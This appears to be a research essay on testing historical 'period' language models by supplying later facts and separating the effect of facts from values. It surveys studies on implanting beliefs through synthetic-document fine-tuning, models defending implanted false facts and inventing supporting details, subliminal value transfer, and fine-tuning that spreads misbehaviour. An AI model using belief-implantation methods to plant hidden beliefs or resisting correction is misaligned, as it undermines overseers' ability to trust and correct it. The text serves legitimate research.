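Further training reduced the citations by rewarding Qwen3-8B for acting on a fact without mentioning its source. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may only have taught the model not to mention the tag. They also checked the model's middle layers by translating their activity into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much less in the trained models than in the original model, which is some evidence that the training did more than stop mentions of the source.

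The trained models also invented supporting details. One model, given a fictitious economic theorem about raising interest rates during deflation, added that the Federal Reserve had followed it in 1937 and that output then rose by 8.4% over two years. A 1913 model told about the schoolchildren might similarly add that their mothers had hired excellent nurses. Its verdict would then rest partly on claims that came from neither the tester nor the evidence.

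Applying this method to a period model would also lose much of the advantage of using a prompt. Training on 10,000 facts with 100 documents each, as Sutradhar and Roger did, requires a million modern documents before the tester supplies any later findings, so the model that receives F may already be m*.

### GPT-1900 and the new physics

Michael Hla's physics trials are the closest existing example of showing a period model later observations. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's page for one version of his model, describes giving the model evidence about the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), blackbody radiation (the glow of hot objects) and radioactive decay. The model had to reason about why nineteenth-century physics could not explain this evidence. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later version scored higher.

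Hla trained the original model further on additional physics texts, then on example physics conversations, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded good reasoning about the contradictions. The score peaked at step 385 of the reinforcement learning. Physicists had discovered the photoelectric effect in 1887 and radioactivity in 1896, so some of the evidence was not strictly new, but many of the most puzzling measurements came after 1900.

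If a period model needs this much training to reason about physics, it will probably also need help to reason about evidence on mothers and children. But the same approach is risky for moral questions. Physicists can check an explanation of the photoelectric effect against further experiments. A tester who rewarded the 1913 model for approving of married women's work would be training it to give the answer the backtest is supposed to check.

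A tester could instead train the model on physics and then ask the moral question, hoping that better reasoning carries over. Hla warns that the physics-trained version should only be expected to do well on physics. It can also process only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time, and the facts, the question and the model's reflection would all have to fit within that limit.

### Training on synthetic documents

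Synthetic document fine-tuning makes a fact much harder to dislodge. Slocum and colleagues began with several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact was true. A modern model listed types of documents that world might contain, proposed specific examples, wrote them in full and revised them once. They then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, averaging about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Belief usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

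Models trained this way mostly kept their beliefs even after the researchers told them that their recent training had included something false. In debates, they often tried to persuade the other model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, longer reasoning made almost no difference. A tester could therefore expect a model to keep a new fact after reflecting on it, but it would probably also keep the finding about schoolchildren if that finding were wrong.

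Training instilled implausible facts less reliably. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but marked it as false when asked to find errors in a text. The probability a model assigned to a fact before training was a good predictor of whether the training would succeed. The facts that matter most could therefore be hard to add. If a model trained on texts up to 1800 defends slavery by predicting that freed people would starve, the later population figures for Jamaica are highly relevant but hard to instill.

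A single question about the schoolchildren will not show whether the training worked, because a model can accept a claim in one setting and reject it in another. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that language models have collections of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs.

A model can also learn a fact without using it. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), Axel Højmark and Jérémy Scheurer of the AI safety organization Apollo Research report that models often recalled facts when asked directly but did not use them in other tasks. Making the training documents more like the test situation helped. In the example of the married woman's job, though, documents resembling that question would discuss whether wives should work, and it is hard to write thousands of those without favoring an answer.

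The opposite problem is that a fact becomes too prominent. Slocum and colleagues found that models sometimes brought up the implanted fact when answering only distantly related questions. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced this. So did adding a special prefix to each document, which taught the model to raise the fact mainly when it saw the prefix. Someone testing a 1913 model would have to mix in old texts instead, since modern web pages would expose the model to the world after 1913.

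A topic's prominence in the new documents could also affect the verdict directly. After training on 40,000 documents about employed mothers' children, the model might give schooling more weight relative to the wife's wishes or the husband's authority. The training would then have changed how much the model values schooling, even if every document were true and free of moral language.

The method also tends to turn uncertain findings into certain ones. Slocum and colleagues found that it worked best when the documents supported the fact directly and consistently, and Sutradhar and Roger's editing step removed hedging altogether. But later findings often need hedges to be stated honestly. A model might learn that employed mothers' children did as well as others, when the evidence shows only that they probably did.

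Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that models trained on documents that flag a claim as false can learn to treat the claim as true. A document explaining that researchers had disproved the prediction that the children would suffer might therefore teach the model that the children did suffer. It would be safer to report how the children fared and leave out the prediction.

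### Who writes the documents?

Modern models wrote the documents in these studies, and the models' habits can affect the whole collection. Højmark and Scheurer once found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic data. They suggest having a model check for unwanted implications, but a modern model may overlook attitudes it shares with the model that wrote the documents.

The documents in Slocum and colleagues' study also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. If thousands of documents describe it as surprising that employed mothers' children did well, they convey both how the children did and what readers were expected to think. Removing the names of people and institutions and other signs of credibility from the documents made little difference to the model's belief in the facts, so a tester can leave out many modern details and need not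 explain, for example, what a developmental psychologist is.

Tone can influence a model even when the factual content stays the same. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained copies of GPT-4.1 on answers to 100 questions about food safety. One copy learned from accurate answers in plain language. Another learned from answers that had the same content but sounded like a wellness magazine and described food as pure or compromised, and a third from pseudoscientific answers. The table shows how credulous each model's answers to other questions were, and higher scores mean more credulous answers.

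| Questions | Original model | Plain, accurate answers | Same content, wellness voice | Pseudoscientific answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Weather | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Control questions | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.93 |

Some of the increase may reflect style. The model that scored the answers could have rated wellness language itself as credulous, and the rise on control questions suggests it did. But the copy trained on the wellness voice also pushed back less against users' dangerous delusions, where its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58. The tone seems to have affected which claims the model challenged as well as how it wrote.

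Developers also use synthetic documents to instill values on purpose. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on synthetic documents that fit its constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave. In related research, Anthropic found that two models given the same alignment training could adopt different values if their earlier training documents described different specifications of good behavior. A tester supplying facts would be using much the same method while trying not to change the model's values.

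Removing loaded words may not be enough to keep new values out. Willison (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, describes an experiment where a model that preferred owls produced lists of numbers, and a copy of GPT-4.1 trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. The researchers saw such effects only when both models shared a base model, so Claude's documents probably could not influence a 1913 model in this way, though their tone and emphasis still could.

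The tester could ask the 1913 model itself to turn the finding into newspaper notices, letters and schoolbook passages. This would keep out modern prose, but the documents might describe the finding as alarming or praise the grandmothers who had taken the absent mothers' place. Period attitudes would then come in with the facts, making it harder for those facts to change the model's verdict. Current period models may also write too poorly to produce thousands of useful documents.

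### Can true statements shift political views?

Even a collection of true, apolitical statements might affect a model's moral views. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found early evidence of something similar in reward models, which score text and help to train other models. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models, to prefer true statements to false ones. The four training datasets covered everyday facts, science, claims about entities in Wikipedia and commonly misunderstood questions.

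The researchers removed the small amount of political content they found in the datasets. They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The preference varied by topic, with the models favoring left-leaning statements about labor unions but right-leaning ones about taxes and the death penalty.

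Writing style did not explain most of the result. A simple model based only on short word sequences showed a similar lean on one dataset but no clear relationship on the other three. Fulay and colleagues left the cause open. Pythia may have learned from modern web text which political views tend to appear alongside accurate science. If so, a 1913 model might shift in a different direction. Its training text often pairs confident scientific prose with support for eugenics, so training it on scientific facts could strengthen that view.

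*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning often shifted several models' scores on political tests, regardless of what was in the training data. Some of the lean that Fulay and colleagues found may therefore be a side effect of training itself, although this doesn't explain why the lean was so consistently to the left.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on seemingly unrelated ones. For example, training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on other tasks. Graham and colleagues found that political views can spread similarly. They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers that were factually defensible and written in dry, academic prose, but leaned either left or right. The models' answers on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment then shifted in the same direction. Even a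 model trained on balanced economics answers ended up to the right of the original.

Putting five of the question-and-answer pairs in the prompt usually moved answers in the same direction, but much less on other subjects. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary chat data into training only partly reduced the shift. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift, while the right-leaning model remained significantly shifted in only two of ten areas. The effect was also smaller in Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google.

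These economics answers argued for a viewpoint, so they are more like a slanted history book than a table of school results. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* gives some reason to expect the effects of training on factual documents to spread less. It reports that training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed their sentiment on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views, however, affected a later task that measured gender bias.

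A tester should therefore supply the new facts through documents rather than through conversations in which the model gives opinions. Even then, a change in the model's answers to direct questions is hard to interpret. A model that becomes more negative about factory farming may have learned how the animals live, or it may have picked up the writer's disapproval.

### Continuing the training on later texts

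A tester could avoid writing documents by continuing the original training. If the cutoff is 1913, the model would learn to predict newspapers, books and reports from 1914, then 1915, and so on. It would learn new facts much as it learned the old ones, along with the concepts needed to understand them. It would also learn from whatever people of those years wrote about right and wrong.

This method may teach attitudes better than it teaches particular findings. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to implant one false fact. A true fact that contradicts nothing might need fewer, but the Jamaican population figures appear in only a few books, while opinions about race appear almost everywhere. A model could absorb a later period's racial attitudes without learning how many people lived in Jamaica in 1844.

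*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in models' training data and the stances the models expressed on eight policy issues. Eight issues is a small sample, and the correlation does not prove that the texts caused the stances, but we would expect it if models absorb the opinions common in their training data.

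The tester could restrict the later texts to census volumes, trade tables and almanacs. This would remove most of the opinions, but each finding might then appear too rarely for the model to learn it. Repeating the findings in many forms would help, but that is essentially synthetic document fine-tuning.

Yakura and colleagues propose a more elaborate version. They would train a model on text up to 1930, then continue training two copies toward 1950, one on a record that includes the Second World War and the other on a record without it. People could then question both models and compare their answers. Almost everything from the period mentions the war, so deleting passages would not be enough, and somebody would have to construct the second record.

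The comparison could bear on Provine's account of why geneticists changed their minds about race crossing. He attributed the change mainly to revulsion at the Nazis rather than to new data on heredity. If only the copy given the record of the war stopped producing condemnations of interracial marriage, that would fit his explanation. It would not show whether facts or values caused the change, because that record contains both reports of the murders and people's horror at them.

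Yakura and colleagues acknowledge a serious problem with validity, because there is no historical record for checking the answers of the copy without the war. They don't claim that either copy would represent a possible history. The comparison would depend on keeping later information out of both copies and specifying exactly how people interact with them. A modern author would also have to invent the newspapers of a peaceful 1943, including their coverage of race, so the second record could carry that author's views into the model.

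They also suggest continuing to train a model on one person's writings up to a chosen date, then comparing its output with what that person wrote later. The later writings provide the historical check that the peaceful 1943 lacks. For a moral backtest, the person could be William Brisbane, the South Carolina minister who freed his slaves after reading a textbook of moral philosophy. A tester could train a copy of the model on what Brisbane wrote before his doubts began, give it the textbook, and compare its answers with his later writings against slavery. But one minister left far less text than a whole period, so many of the copy's answers might still reflect the period more than Brisbane.

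## What experiment would separate the effect of facts from the effect of values?

Nobody seems to have published a study that gives a period model later facts and then scores its moral verdicts. The closest work is by Yakura and colleagues, who collected Talkie's verdicts on twelve moral questions but supplied no later facts, because they were studying how meeting an old point of view affects living people. In the comments on a forum post, *Taking the Training Wheels Off*, a reader described an informal trial in which they talked to Talkie about homosexuality and found it easy to sway, but they supplied attitudes rather than findings and didn't count the results. The design described here therefore draws on evidence about people, period models and ways of adding facts, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

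### Four conditions

For the earlier case of the 1913 model and the married woman's job, the tester writes two passages. Passage F reports how the children of employed mothers did at school. Passage V conveys later values without evidence, for example that a wife's wish to work deserves as much weight as her husband's wish that she stay at home. The model receives neither passage, F alone, V alone, or both, and then gets the same reflection prompt each time.

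The passages can be supplied in the prompt or through further training, but the method should be the same for F and V. Otherwise, an effect of the method could be mistaken for a difference between the effects of facts and values.

Suppose the model approves of the job in these percentages of runs. The figures are invented.

| | Later values withheld | Later values given |
|---|---|---|
| Later facts withheld | 20% | 60% |
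| Later facts given | 35% | 80% |

The facts alone raise approval by 35 − 20 = 15 points, and the values alone raise it by 60 − 20 = 40. If the two effects simply added up, approval with both would be 75%. It is 80%, and the extra 5 points are the interaction:

80 − 35 − 60 + 20 = 5

A positive interaction means that the facts have more effect on a model that also has the later values. This could easily happen, because someone who thinks a wife should do as she likes unless it hurts somebody can object only that it does hurt somebody, and F removes that objection.

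Because of the interaction, no single number measures how much of the rise from 20% to 80% is due to facts. Facts add 15 points if they come before the values and 20 if they come after. The 15-point figure is the relevant one for a full-information account, in which the facts go to people as they are, not to people who already have somebody else's values.

The experiment should include the condition with values and no facts, even though no theory of idealization addresses it. A tester who ran only the other three would see 20%, 35% and 80%, and would attribute 45 points to the values without discovering that 5 of those depended on the facts. This condition also helps check for leakage.

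Detecting a 15-point effect reliably takes about 135 runs per condition, while detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 2,500. But extra runs of one passage only measure the effect of its wording more precisely, and that may differ from the effect of the facts it contains. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that editing a story to push toward blaming or excusing the narrator flipped about 9% to 12% of modern models' verdicts, and that changing its perspective flipped more than a fifth. The tester should therefore write several dozen versions of each passage and compare results across them.

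### Moral questions on which the facts have no bearing

Some of the 15 points may come from values that F conveyed by accident. Spillover items are meant to detect this. They are moral questions to which the supplied facts about school marks are irrelevant, such as whether a doctor may end the life of a dying patient who asks for it. If F still moves the model toward the later consensus on these items, something other than the finding must have caused the shift.

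Suppose F raises agreement with the later consensus on the spillover items by 12 points on average. Subtracting this from the 15 leaves only 3 points to credit to the facts. The subtraction relies on two equations:

change on the main question = effect of the facts + leakage on the main question

change on the spillover items = leakage on the spillover items

The difference between the two changes equals the effect of the facts only if leakage is the same in both places. This assumption can fail in several ways.

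A passage about employed mothers is more likely to convey an attitude to women than to euthanasia. If so, leakage is greater on the main question, and even 3 points overstates the effect of facts. The tester can correct for this by including spillover items closer to the topic, such as whether a married woman of sixty with no children should have a job. The school marks of other women's children are irrelevant to her case, but almost every later value about wives' independence applies to it. If approval of her job also rises by 15 points, there is probably no effect of facts left to explain.

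Leakage can also be greater on the spillover items, particularly if the model was initially more evenly divided on them. Its approval rate can shift more easily from 50% of runs than from 2%, so the spillover items should start with approval rates similar to the main question's.

Some spillover may be rational. Respectable writers of 1913 predicted that employed mothers would ruin their children. If the model learns that they were wrong, it has some reason to doubt their prediction that interracial couples would be miserable. If its view of interracial marriage then changed, the cause would be evidence, but the subtraction would count the change as leaked values. Items are safer when the model's reason for its verdict contains no prediction, as with Talkie's view that murder is too dreadful to punish too severely.

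The condition with values and no facts gives a partial check on the assumption of equal leakage. Suppose V raises the main question by 40 points and the spillover items by 32, which is 1.25 times as much effect on the main question. A leak that moves the spillover items by 12 points should then move the main question by 15, which accounts for the whole apparent effect of the facts. If V raised the spillover items by 50 points instead, the same leak would account for 9.6 points on the main question and leave 5.4 for the facts. The 32 and the 50 are invented too. This method assumes that any values leaking in with F resemble the values in V, which seems easier to defend than equal leakage.

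Spillover items should also include questions on which opinion has grown stricter since the cutoff, such as whether a mill may employ ten-year-olds. A model that had absorbed later values would approve of this less than before. If F makes the model approve more of both child labor and wives having jobs, the model has probably just become more agreeable.

The screening by Yakura and colleagues would be a good source of items. They kept 41 of more than 400 survey questions, removing predictions as well as questions of fact. One prediction they dropped was whether government lotteries would produce an unwholesome gambling spirit. A tester needs spillover items that pass this screen, but a main question whose answer depends on the kind of prediction it removes. Two people could independently judge whether F bears on each item, and should do so before anyone sees a result.

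### Text that changes a verdict without informing it

Adding irrelevant text can change a model's verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, mild stories before moral questions. Some were pleasant, such as a description of a picnic, some were unpleasant, such as a description of a foul smell, and others were neutral. In a small version of Llama, the unpleasant stories lowered the probability of choosing the option that follows ordinary moral rules by more than 30% on average, even in cases as clear as whether to help a hit-and-run victim. The neutral and pleasant stories lowered it too. In GPT-4.1, a far more capable model, the stories made no clear difference on two of the three sets of questions. Period models are closer in ability to the small Llama, so testers should expect irrelevant text to affect their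 verdicts too.

A condition with no added text is therefore a poor comparison for one with F. The tester should also run a condition with irrelevant later facts, such as that doctors learned to treat diabetes with insulin and that farmhouses could pick up concerts by wireless. This passage should be as long as F and about as cheerful, since F contains good news about children. This condition also tests whether news from a more advanced age makes the model defer to that age in general.

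Suppose the irrelevant facts raise approval of the wife's job from 20% to 26% and also raise approval on the spillover items by 6 points. Compared with this condition, F raises approval on the main question by only 9 points and on the spillover items by 6, so the difference is again 3 points. Subtracting the irrelevant facts' 6 points from the earlier estimate of 3 would count them twice, because the 12 points of spillover already included them.

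Another condition supplies true later facts that count against the consensus. For example, American researchers found that children who had spent long hours in day care were slightly more likely to be aggressive at school. If this finding lowers approval and F raises it, the model is responding to the content of the passages. If both raise approval, the model may be treating any modern-sounding discussion of working mothers as a hint about the expected answer. A fair version of F would include the day care finding too, just as the evidence on Jamaica covered both population and sugar. But the tester learns more about how the model uses evidence by first presenting the favorable and unfavorable findings separately.

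The forum reader's conversation with Talkie suggests why hints matter. When the questions were framed neutrally, Talkie's answer was that homosexuals belonged in asylums, not jails. When the framing was positive, its answer was that homosexuality was a harmless vice, but that homosexuals should still be kept out of the military. The reader had the impression that Talkie would agree with any positive framing for the length of an answer, perhaps because it is a small model.

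The values-only condition (V) could be invalid, because a model that merely repeats the attitude of the last paragraph could produce the 60% approval without adopting any new value. To check, the tester can follow V with a passage that praises wives who stay at home. If approval falls from 60% to 5%, the model was repeating the attitude of the latest passage. The tester can run the same check after the facts (F). If the model then drops its verdict but still reports the school results correctly, it was probably not basing the verdict on them.

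### Does the model believe the facts?

A model can learn a later fact and keep the belief that the fact contradicts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports an experiment that changed a fact by rewriting every statement of it in a model's training data. The model began giving the new answer and almost entirely stopped giving the old one. But when asked whether each answer was correct, it answered yes for both. Each document had stated the new fact without denying the old one.

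A 1913 model trained on F might likewise give the fact that employed mothers' children did well at school, yet still answer yes when asked whether such children do badly. The tester has to ask about both and expect the old prediction to remain unless something removes it.

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), which inserted 542 facts into three modern models, uses three kinds of question that a tester could copy. A single-hop question asks for the fact itself, such as how the marks of employed mothers' children compared with those of other children. A model that can answer only this kind has memorized a sentence. A multi-hop question requires combining the fact with other information, for example to estimate what share of these children should win a prize if a town gives prizes to the best tenth of its pupils. A causal question asks what follows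 from the fact, such as what would happen to a school's results if the local mill began hiring wives.

These questions belong in separate conversations from the moral question, because asking about school marks immediately beforehand would make them seem more important.

It is better to keep all the runs, including those in which the model rejects the finding, and adjust afterwards for how much F changes acceptance. The model might accept the finding mainly in runs where it was already inclined to approve of the job, in which case discarding the other runs would exaggerate the effect. If F raises acceptance of the finding from 10% to 70% and raises approval by 15 points, then coming to believe the finding raises approval by about 15 / 0.6 = 25 points, provided F affects the verdict only through that belief. If spillover reduces the 15 points to 3, the estimate falls to about 5 points.

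### A modern model of the same size

If a new finding doesn't change the 1913 model's verdict, the model may simply be too weak to connect the two. For Talkie, a tester can check this with its modern twin, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, which was trained on an equal amount of modern web text. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie does about as well as the twin on core language and number tasks, although it does worse overall. If the twin also gives incoherent reasons when it reflects on married women's work, a subject much discussed on the modern web, the problem is probably the model's size, not the values of 1930.

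The twin can't directly show the effect of F, because it has presumably already read similar findings. An invented custom would be more useful, because neither model can have learned a later verdict on it. Suppose parents on an imaginary island make their sons sleep outdoors all winter. Both models would probably disapprove. The tester then tells them that doctors examined the boys for ten years and found them as healthy as other children. If the twin becomes more approving and Talkie doesn't, Talkie is worse at using facts in moral judgments, and its failure to respond to F is weak evidence about its values. If both become more approving of the island custom but only the twin approves of the wife's job, the cause is more likely what Talkie absorbed from its period.

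The twin has no chat version, so the tester must either compare it with Talkie's base version or give it the same chat training that Talkie received. A commercial chat model would be a worse substitute. When Yakura and colleagues used GPT-5.5, it did not take a side in 94 of 300 preliminary answers, and they had to limit its first reply to two options that were not given to Talkie.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on how probable they found each answer, but they could not compete with commercial models at writing answers freely. So the tester should probably let the model reflect in writing and then take the verdict from its probabilities, dividing the probability of "right" by the combined probability of "right" and "wrong". This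 gives a graded score from every run, but it doesn't improve the reflection, which is the kind of free writing at which period models are weak.

### Four requirements for validity

Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for experiments in which living people question a period model. All four apply here, although this experiment studies the model rather than the people.

| Requirement | What it asks | What it demands of this experiment |
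|---|---|---|
| Historical grounding | What material is the model's picture of the period based on? | Treat the starting 20% as a fact about surviving print, not about the people of 1913 |
| Temporal integrity | Does the cutoff hold in the whole system, and not only in the base model? | Let nothing later than 1913 in except the passages under test |
| Interaction specification | What exactly took place, and how much of it did the researchers fix beforehand? | Fix the passages, items, prompt and number of runs before the first run |
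| Comparative attribution | What does the comparison hold constant, and what can it not? | Match the passages in length, tone and style, and measure any differences that remain |

Yakura and colleagues observe that temporal integrity and comparative attribution cause problems that ordinary experiments don't have. Later information can leak past a period model's cutoff, and the model has no perfect control because no available model differs from it only in its cutoff. The second problem mostly disappears here because the same model is used in all four conditions, but it returns when the tester brings in the twin. A series of models with different cutoffs, such as Ranke-4B, would help with the comparison because its members differ in little besides the cutoff date.

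The cutoff problem becomes harder here because the tester deliberately adds facts from after the cutoff and has to show that nothing else got through. As Yakura and colleagues warn, the tester can't establish this by asking the model. If the tester supplied F by further training, one check is to run Luo and colleagues' event test before and after that training. Training on facts about schoolchildren should not give the model information about the moon landing. This check would not detect leaked values, which is another reason to include spillover items.

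Interaction specification limits a tester's freedom the most. Yakura and colleagues warn that choices about prompts and which answers to keep can create the contrast that a study then reports. To avoid tuning the reflection prompt toward the answer they hope for, the tester could develop it on the island custom and similar invented cases, then use it unchanged on the real questions.

### Who chooses the facts?

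So far F contains one or two findings about schoolchildren. A real test would need many more, and whoever picks them can decide the result. Limiting F to later findings about what was already true at the cutoff is reasonable, but thousands would still qualify.

Any experts asked to list the facts will already know the outcome. Yakura and colleagues note that what living people say about the past may reflect their knowledge of later events, and every living labor historian knows that married women went to work and that most people came to approve. The tester can still keep the experts from knowing which question the model will answer, its earlier answers, and the results so far. This prevents them from adjusting the list to change a disappointing result, but not from thinking of children's welfare before the husband's authority.

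The tester can remove the expert's discretion by announcing a fixed source in advance, so that F consists of, say, every numerical finding in a named encyclopedia's articles on women's employment. Anyone can then repeat the selection without being able to adjust it, but the source's bias remains. Fixed lists of later events already exist, such as the nearly 5,000 descriptions from The New York Times's "On This Day" feature that Levine and colleagues used, and the Wikipedia timelines behind Luo and colleagues' test. These lists are mostly about wars, laws and elections. They would give the 1913 model the fact that Congress outlawed sex discrimination in hiring in 1964, which reveals the winning side, but probably nothing about school marks. Encyclopedia articles contain more findings, but their editors chose what to include with the later consensus in mind. A few long articles would also exceed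 the 8,192 tokens that TypewriterLM can take in at once.

The third option is to have the model generate the questions. Before giving any facts, the tester prompts it to list what it would need to know to decide whether a married woman should take a job, and then looks up the answers. This fits the theories best, because the facts will bear on concerns the model already expresses. It also keeps the tester from choosing the topics. If the model's questions are whether working wives have dirtier homes, husbands who drink more, and children who die younger, the tester supplies those findings, whether or not they favor married women working.

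The weakness of letting the model choose the questions is that people don't ask about what they have never thought to care about. A model trained on planters' books might produce questions about what emancipation would do to the price of sugar, but none about what happened to families whom owners could no longer separate. Answering only its questions would leave out the facts it never requested, whereas Railton's fully informed person knows them whether or not anyone asked. A weak model may also produce vague questions, or questions that nobody can answer without taking sides, such as whether paid work makes women coarse. A modern person still writes the replies, so modern values could enter through them.

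The model's own questions seem the best place to start, because the other two methods let later people decide what matters. A fixed source could supply the answers where it has them. The tester should then repeat the experiment with a list of facts compiled by experts, including some who sympathize with the period's view. If the model approves of the wife's job only with the experts' list, the tester should identify which facts made the difference and consider whether its questions missed them by oversight or whether they mattered only to the experts.

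### Reading the results

The most likely patterns are these.

| Does the model accept the facts? | Verdict on the main question | Spillover items | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Moves toward the later consensus | Hardly move | The facts changed the verdict |
| Yes | Moves toward the later consensus | Move about as much | Values came in with the facts, or the model became agreeable |
| Yes | Moves only when V is present too | Hardly move with F alone | The facts matter only to someone with later values |
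| Yes | Doesn't move | Don't move | The period's values don't depend on these facts, or the model can't use them |
| No | Doesn't move | Don't move | The tester hasn't yet supplied the facts |

In the third pattern, approval might be 20% with neither passage, 22% with facts, 40% with values and 80% with both. The interaction is then 80 − 22 − 40 + 20 = 38 points, much larger than the effect of either passage alone. The result that bears on a full-information account is the effect of the facts alone, which raise the 1913 model's approval by only 2 points. A tester who compared only the 20% and 80% figures might wrongly conclude that knowledge had moved the model to the later consensus.

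Low capability matters most in the fourth pattern. If a model ignores F but responds sensibly to the report about the island boys, it can evidently use facts in moral judgments, so its refusal to approve of the wife's job is some evidence about its values. If it ignores the island report too, the experiment has failed and the tester should wait for a better model. Low capability can also produce a false success, because a model that can't reason may repeat the attitude it read most recently. The contrary facts are the best protection against this, since a model that only repeats a passage's attitude will tend to treat good and bad evidence alike.

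Giving the same verdict on every run isn't a sign that a model has reflected well. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training language models on moral arguments that the models scored themselves. Their verdicts became more consistent but no more accurate, and they accepted the user's framing more often. If a tester tried to improve a period model's reflection this way, the model might consistently approve of married women working, yet have approved just as firmly of the opposite if the user had framed the question that way.

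The later consensus may also be wrong. Suppose every control works, the model believes the facts and reasons well about the island, and it still disagrees with people today. The disagreement may come from a bad value of its period, or from something true that later generations forgot. The two-by-two design can't distinguish these explanations, because it measures distance from the later consensus, not from the truth.

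The tester can, however, use a later consensus that people have since abandoned to check how much the model's agreement with people today counts as evidence. In a 1937 Fortune magazine poll, about two-thirds of Americans favored sterilizing people then called mental defectives. For a model with a cutoff of 1913, this is a later majority view, as is approval of married women's work. The tester could give the model the true findings available by 1937, have it reflect, and see whether it moves toward favoring sterilization. If it does so as readily as it moves toward approving of married women's work, the method leads to whatever view became popular next, and the model's agreement with people today is no evidence that either is right. If the facts move it toward today's view of working wives but not toward the 1937 view of sterilization, the tester has better reason to trust it on questions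 where nobody yet knows what later generations will think.
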